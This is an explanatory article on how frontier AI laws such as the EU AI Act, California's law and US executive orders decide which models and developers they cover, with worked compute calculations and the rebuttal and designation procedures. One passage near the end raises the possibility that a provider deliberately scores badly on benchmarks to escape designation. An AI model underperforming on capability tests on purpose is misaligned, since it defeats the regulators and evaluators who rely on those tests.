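# How laws define which frontier AI models and developers they cover: thresholds, rebuttable presumptions and designation

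## How a law decides which AI models and developers it covers

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Depending on the law, a developer may have to test its model for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the risks, report serious incidents or protect the model against theft. The European Union has had a law of this kind, the AI Act, since 2024, and California, New York and Illinois later passed their own. Each law covers only some models and developers, so it needs a scope test, a rule that determines which ones must comply. Models and developers that meet the test are called covered models and covered developers.

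A law cannot rely on the word "frontier" alone to define which models it covers. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*, the word describes a model's position relative to the best models of the moment, so a model can be on the frontier one year and well behind it the next. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, when a statute leaves such a term undefined, some firms comply with rules that don't apply to them and others unknowingly break rules that do.

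### Why scope comes before measurement

It is hard for a law to cover only the models that could do serious harm, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, and testing is one of the duties these laws impose. If a law covered only models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid the law by never testing for them.

A thief can copy a model's files as soon as they exist, so a duty to guard them has to begin during training, before there is a finished model to examine. The Institute for Law & AI notes that developers cannot readily predict a frontier model's abilities before building it, and may not know all of them afterwards. Legislators therefore use a proxy that they can measure early and that tends to go along with danger.

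Any proxy will misclassify some models. A test is over-inclusive when it covers models that do not pose the risk the law is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it leaves out models that do. Over-inclusion takes up money and attention. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, likens it to a tax on developers of fairly harmless models, in the form of audits and reports. Under-inclusion leaves dangerous models unmonitored. The same test can make both errors. For example, a size threshold may cover a large but unremarkable model and miss a smaller one whose developers used better methods.

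Setting a compute threshold means weighing the risk of missing dangerous models against the burden on developers of harmless ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the options at the time. A threshold above the largest existing models would cover only the next generation, whose abilities were the hardest to predict, but might miss a dangerous model already in use. A threshold well below the frontier would give a wide margin of safety but burden many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless. US policy at the time took the first approach, while the EU set its threshold roughly at the frontier.

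### Threshold, presumption and designation

Once legislators have a proxy, they can give it one of three legal forms, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

With a fixed threshold, whether the law covers a model depends only on a number. California, for example, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A regulator who brings a case has to prove that the developer exceeded the threshold, and the developer can dispute the count. Evidence that a model is harmless or dangerous does not change whether the law covers it, even if the model is just under the threshold.

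A rebuttable presumption also starts from a number, but the developer can contest the result. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". To rebut the presumption, the provider must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it does not present systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The provider bears the burden of proof, so the model stays covered if the evidence is inconclusive.

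Designation is a regulator's decision about one particular model, service or firm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations after considering criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. The Commission has to justify the designation, so a model is not designated if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers can contest a designation afterwards through a procedure set out in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The United States has a similar but voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks of a model's cyber capabilities and to decide from the results whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*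 (2026).

The burden of proof matters more here than in many areas of law because the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive. Benchmarks can give conflicting results, and a failure to find a dangerous ability may only mean that the testers did not look hard enough. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer has to show that the model should not be covered, so it stays covered if the evidence is unclear. Designation requires the regulator to make the case for coverage, so unclear evidence can leave the model uncovered and the public exposed to the risk. A fixed threshold avoids the argument about danger, which makes it easy to apply but also means that nobody can correct its mistakes case by case.

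A law can combine these forms, as the EU's does. According to the Institute for Law & AI, crossing the EU threshold is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, because the Commission can designate a model below it. By contrast, a developer whose model stays below California's threshold knows that it does not count as a frontier model.

### Tests on the model and tests on the firm

Under all three forms, lawmakers must still choose what to measure. They can measure properties of a model, such as its training compute (the total number of operations used to train it) or its score on a capability test. They can also use an entity-based test, which measures properties of a firm, such as its annual revenue, research spending or headcount.

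Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A revenue threshold is practical because a company knows its revenue from its accounts, and the figure does not change when engineers find a cheaper way to train. But revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A well-funded startup with hardly any sales can train an enormous model, while a software company with billions in sales may never train one.

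The American state laws use both kinds of test. In California, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the strictest duties. Requiring both of two conditions covers fewer firms and guards against over-inclusion, while requiring either one covers more firms and guards against under-inclusion.

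### How to count training compute

All these laws rely on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. All of this is done with arithmetic, and each multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

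FLOP in this sense is an amount, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, like kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU threshold.

There are two common ways to estimate the total. The European Commission describes both in its guidelines and lets providers choose.

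**From the architecture.** For the standard design of language model, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* where the six comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass, which produces the prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations. Two plus four makes six.

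Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a good example, because the company published the figures. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American one. The EU's presumption therefore applies to a model trained with this much compute, but in California the model would not make its developer a frontier developer, however large the company's revenue. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters.

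Under the formula, a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The calculation is different for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. Epoch AI's documentation, *Estimation*, counts only these active parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU threshold, although the model has more than twice as many parameters as Meta's.

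**From the hardware.** The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by their utilisation and by the time they ran:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, and Meta reported 38–43% for its largest model. Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

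20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run's total is also between the EU and American thresholds. The run would pass the EU threshold after about two weeks, but would need to continue for 145 days in all to pass the American one. Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. The total falls to 4.7 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and rises to 7.8 × 10^25 at 50%. Both totals are still between the thresholds, but the same uncertainty could determine whether a developer closer to a threshold passes it.

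The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin leaves no doubt about which side of the EU threshold Meta's model falls on, but a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could be on either side.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute have much wider margins of error. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. The best are accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, and the most speculative, including its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, only to within a factor of about 31. Because the EU and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, a regulator without the power to demand records may be unable to tell which laws apply when a developer publishes neither its model's design nor its hardware use. A burden of proof on the regulator is therefore harder to meet than it looks, even when the only question is whether a model exceeds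 a numerical threshold.

Both methods also depend on some agreement about which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run, and not fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The EU counts fine-tuning and the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

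### How compute entered the law

Compute thresholds came into American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", and its main definition relied on judgement, because a model had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company planning a training run would have struggled to know in advance whether its model would meet that definition. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and set interim thresholds until those existed. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order also set a threshold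 of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The order did little more than require companies to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's files and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. According to Maldonado, the first model to cross 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released the following month. By that account, no released model exceeded the general threshold during the almost fifteen months it was in force. California, New York and Illinois now use 10^26 as their threshold.

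Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for such thresholds while the order was in force. Their most practical argument is that developers can calculate training compute in advance. A large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully, and their plans contain the figures needed for the calculation. Capability tests and user counts are not available that early.

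They also argued that compute correlates with capability. Experiments had shown that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to mean greater abilities. This makes compute harder to cheat on than a benchmark, where a developer might lower its model's score without weakening the model. A developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or designs. A high threshold spares universities and small firms because such large training runs cost so much. Heim and Koessler put the chip time at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run.

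Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts errors, errors predict abilities and abilities predict risk, but each prediction is imprecise, and critics argue that the link between compute and ability weakens every year as training methods improve. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards each model needs would then depend on tests of the model itself.

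That argument supports a rebuttable presumption better than a fixed threshold. If the number is only a filter, a developer should be able to show that its model should not be covered, and Heim and Koessler welcomed the EU's presumption for that reason. A fixed threshold, which a developer cannot contest, is easier to defend when the duties it triggers are light, as the reporting duties in the 2023 order were.

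## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP and how a provider can rebut it

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act use 10^25 FLOP as a filter whose result a developer can dispute, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act, but the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to either article.

The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The duties are the same wherever the provider is based. The model must also be general-purpose. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. This test is only indicative. A model that can only forecast the weather or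 play chess is not covered, even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

### From compute to systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

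The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The law therefore infers capabilities from compute and risk from capabilities, and a provider can challenge either inference.

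The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the best models improve, but the threshold in Article 51 stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. A provider whose model barely exceeds the threshold therefore has a better case for rebuttal over time.

Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it has high-impact capabilities, even without a decision by the Commission, because the threshold only creates a presumption. The European Commission takes a narrower position in its FAQ, where it says it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model. That is reassuring for smaller developers, but it rests on the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

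Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk, so they have an extra reason to try to rebut the presumption.

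### What counts towards 10^25

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training but does not list what belongs in it. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply the rule as follows:

| Activity | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |
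| Synthetic data | Generating data that stays private, including samples the provider discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training a model whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training the parent model in distillation, or a reward model that scores answers during training |
| Research and testing | | Evaluations, red-teaming, and experiments that only teach the engineers something |

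If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have found the best ten without generating the rest. Public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it gains similar abilities with less compute. The developer counts the compute used to produce those outputs, if they are private, but not the much larger amount used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay far below 10^25 FLOP even if the larger model far exceeded it.

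Each operation counts once, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Developers increasingly train with low-precision numbers because chips process them faster, but this doesn't reduce the count. The Commission also expects developers to document the assumptions behind their estimate and how uncertain it is, even if the estimate falls within the 30% margin.

Training compute adds up across versions of a model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it treats everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold a year after release if its provider spends another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life,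 though a provider might object that a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment".

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Companies often adapt models that others trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider, so the Commission offers an indicative test. Under this test, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. The Commission reasons that a modification of that size will change the model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the model's risks would change.

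A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk, modifiers that do not know its training compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adapts a very large model can therefore use more compute before reaching the cutoff if the original developer has published its training compute.

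If the original model has systemic risk, a company that passes the one-third threshold takes on all the safety duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission. Otherwise, the documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the test and described the test as mainly forward-looking.

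The test can also leave a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model has used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally become a provider. The first company's model remains below the threshold. Neither company would therefore expect to have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider because the one-third figure is only indicative.

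### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before a large run begins, because companies plan these runs in advance, and notify the Commission based on that estimate. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep checking it during training.

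The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. According to Recital 112 (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya), early notice lets officials prepare for a model's release and start talking to its provider. Early notice matters most for a planned open-source release, because safeguards may be harder to put in place once anyone can download the model.

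If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What a rebuttal has to show

A provider may submit arguments with its notification that, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. The word "exceptionally" implies that rebuttals should be rare. The Commission says in its guidelines that models above the threshold typically present such risks, but that some may not.

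Most providers would try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, a provider should submit whatever it knows about the model's capabilities at the time, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, the provider can forecast the results from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods, the tools it is likely to use and the length of text it can handle.

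The Commission then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. This timing can hurt a provider that notifies before training, because the Commission compares the finished model's expected abilities with those of existing models, and better models may exist by the time it is released. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 8 × 10^25.

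A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed on this ground. They do not let a provider rely on existing or planned safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that these make a risk acceptable without removing it. If such measures counted, a provider could avoid the duty to manage a model's risks just by promising to put them in place.

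The provider bears the burden of proof. If it disputes the model's capabilities, the test under the guidelines is whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a standard that also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated and do not show that the model poses no systemic risk.

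Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whichever way it decides. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains detailed procedures for testing models and imposing fines, but it does not cover rebuttals.

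The missing deadline matters because the provider's duties apply from the moment its model meets the legal condition, and filing arguments does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the decision rested on incomplete or wrong information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds.

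If the Commission rejects a rebuttal, the model is confirmed as having systemic risk. Article 52 lets a provider request a reassessment six months after a designation, if it has new reasons, but does not give that right to a provider whose rebuttal has failed. In this respect, a provider whose model is above the threshold is worse off than one whose model is below it but was designated by the Commission. The Commission has softened the rule in its published answers, which say it may consider evidence submitted after the notification and may set conditions for a future reassessment. The provider can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

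### A hypothetical provider in 2027

Suppose a company decides on 11 January 2027 to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of the tokens will be private synthetic text from the company's older model, which has 200 billion parameters. The company expects to generate 3 trillion tokens and discard two thirds of them. Generating text takes only the forward pass, so its multiplier is two instead of six. The company also sets aside 5 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its estimate is:

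Pre-training: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Synthetic data: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Later training: 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting the discarded text puts the model over the threshold. If the company had to count only the trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company now knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it has until 25 January to notify the Commission. It does so on 22 January, reporting 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and attaching its calculation. It also argues that the model will not match the most advanced ones, citing benchmark scores forecast from its smaller models. The low total helps its case. The company leaves out its plans for filtering dangerous requests because they would not help.

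Pre-training starts on 1 February and lasts 100 days. If the company has generated all the synthetic text by then, its cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP on about 10 May, two days before the run ends. From that day the company has the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, even though the Commission has not yet answered.

In late May the company sends the finished model's benchmark scores, which are higher than it forecast. The Commission finds that they undermine the company's argument. It sends a draft refusal on 14 June, considers the company's reply and rejects the rebuttal on 20 July. The company's duties have applied since 10 May, so the rejection does not change them. If the company had released the model on 1 June without assessing the risks, it would already have been in breach.

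If the scores had been poor and the Commission had accepted the rebuttal on 20 July, the duties would have ended that day, after about ten weeks. If the company then spent another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning in October and the model improved markedly, the Commission would still consider it the same model, and the company would have to notify again.

### The public record since August 2026

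The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gave providers already training or planning a model with systemic risk two weeks from that date to notify it, but could not fine them for another year. In its FAQ, the Commission calls notification one of the simpler duties and asks providers to notify "without any further delay", which suggests that some had not yet done so.

The Commission has not said how many notifications it has received. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, has been receiving information from providers and talking with them about compliance since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office prefers to settle questions through these discussions and uses its formal powers if they fail.

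Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list was publicly known by early December 2026, and the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not mention one. No attempt at a rebuttal was publicly known either, but a provider could have made one privately, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals.

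The AI Office seems to have a working view of which providers are covered. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Safety incidents at AI laboratories then became the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. These questions concern how the companies manage risk, and Uuk gives no indication that either company disputes that the Act covers its models.

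The same newsletter describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these, including the compute figures. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August 2026 the office can demand access to a model to test it, which would let it check a provider's claims about capabilities more directly than its claims about compute.

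Without a list, outsiders have to work out which models have systemic risk. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, concludes that two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, do because of their size, their technical advances and their place at the frontier. Those are reasonable grounds for a guess, but they cannot establish when the duties begin. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a 2026 release can share that extra time if its provider built it from the same pre-training run as one of those models. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is legally new may require unpublished details of its training.

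## The European Commission's power to designate models that the threshold misses

Distilled and unusually efficient models can be very capable without reaching 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Under Recital 111, these decisions complement the threshold and rest on an "overall assessment" of several criteria.

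Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. In both cases it applies the criteria in Annex XIII.

### The seven criteria

*Annex XIII* mixes figures that a provider can look up with questions on which experts could disagree:

| Criterion | What the Commission can measure | What calls for judgement |
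|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Their number | Whether to count all of them or only the active ones |
| (b) Training data | Number of tokens | Quality |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or the cost, time or energy of training | How far below 10^25 is still close enough |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | The types of data the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences | What counts as state of the art for each type |
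| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Test scores and the tools the model can use | Which tests matter, and how autonomous, adaptable and scalable the model is |
| (f) Market reach | Number of registered business users in the EU | Whether the model has a high impact on the EU market |
| (g) Registered end users | Their number | How many are enough |

The annex doesn't weight the criteria and gives only one number, the 10,000 business users in criterion (f). The first three criteria also overlap, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. A model that the threshold misses will usually be modest by at least some of these three measures, so the Commission would have to justify designating it mainly by its test results or its users.

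The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only one criterion, so the Commission still has to weigh the others and adopt a decision, whereas crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers duties without a decision. Counting registered users can miss a popular open-source model, because companies can often download and run it without registering with its provider.

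It is unclear whether a model's reach alone can justify a designation. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities or impact, and Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a widely used model that lacks them could argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

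The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by using delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend Annex XIII under Article 52(4). It also promised, in its published answers on general-purpose models, to clarify how it would classify them. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, based on an internal document, that the Commission had made the designation criteria a low priority for the year.

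### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as a member and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

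Panel members can start preparing an alert whenever they choose. If they need unpublished information about a model, the member leading the work can ask the Commission to demand it from the provider, provided at least a third of the panel supports the request. The Commission's AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it foresees a risk to confidential data. The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence, and the Commission must publish the conclusions of those hearings.

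Issuing the alert takes a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. *Article 90* of the Act requires the panel to give its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point at the provider. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may investigate. It can test the model, demand documents and require the provider to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An alert can lead to a designation, but the Commission does not have to follow the panel's view.

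Article 90 of the Act allows an alert on two grounds: that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(4) refers only to the first ground, although the second fits designation better. The omission probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after either kind of alert.

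### What a provider can do about a designation

Article 52 does not give a hearing to a provider whose model the Commission plans to designate. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 give providers at least 21 days to comment in writing before a fine, but do not cover designations. A provider would have to rely instead on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives anyone facing an adverse individual decision the right to be heard, to see the file and to receive reasons.

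After the Commission designates a model, the provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation stays in force during the proceedings unless a court suspends it. EU judges tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments and look mainly for manifest errors, so a provider may do better by challenging the procedure or the Commission's reading of the Act than by disputing what a benchmark shows.

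A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision. The request must include objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Reassessment suits a provider whose circumstances have changed, for instance because newer models have overtaken its own or many of its users have left. The request must give new reasons, so a provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to court instead. The deadline for going to court passes about four months before the provider can first request a reassessment.

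### Measuring capability and reach

In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced a collection of six studies by outside experts on how to classify models under the Act. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. Two of them directly address the criteria that matter most for designation.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one score. They collected the results of more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models from one another. Their worked example gives each of four benchmarks a weight:

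| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, each a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator chooses. The example reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. To save money, developers would run the cheap tests first and stop if the model did badly.

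The formula makes the comparison consistent, but someone must still choose the reference model, and that choice largely determines which models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the regulator and recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Because the threshold would rise with the best models, older models would drop out of the category over time. A general score is also a weak indicator of a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. Another study in the collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks.

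A provider might also try to score badly on benchmarks on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the harm to its reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also use the regulator's result if the regulator got much better performance from the model with the provider's stated methods.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, which excludes those who only read an article it wrote. They are mainly concerned with bias. A political slant in a chatbot's answers may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly real already.

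Downloads and press coverage are poor measures of use, and people who answer surveys often do not know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that companies offering access to models report monthly user numbers, counting only people who send more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Companies would start reporting at perhaps a few thousand users, but a model's reach would count towards systemic risk only once it had millions of users. Röttger and colleagues do not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to require these reports.

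Designating a model for its reach may also impose duties that don't address the risks its reach creates. Röttger and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply with the Act, concentrated on dangers from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model against theft, for example, does not reduce political slant in its answers, although the general duty to assess and reduce risks could still help.

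### A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP

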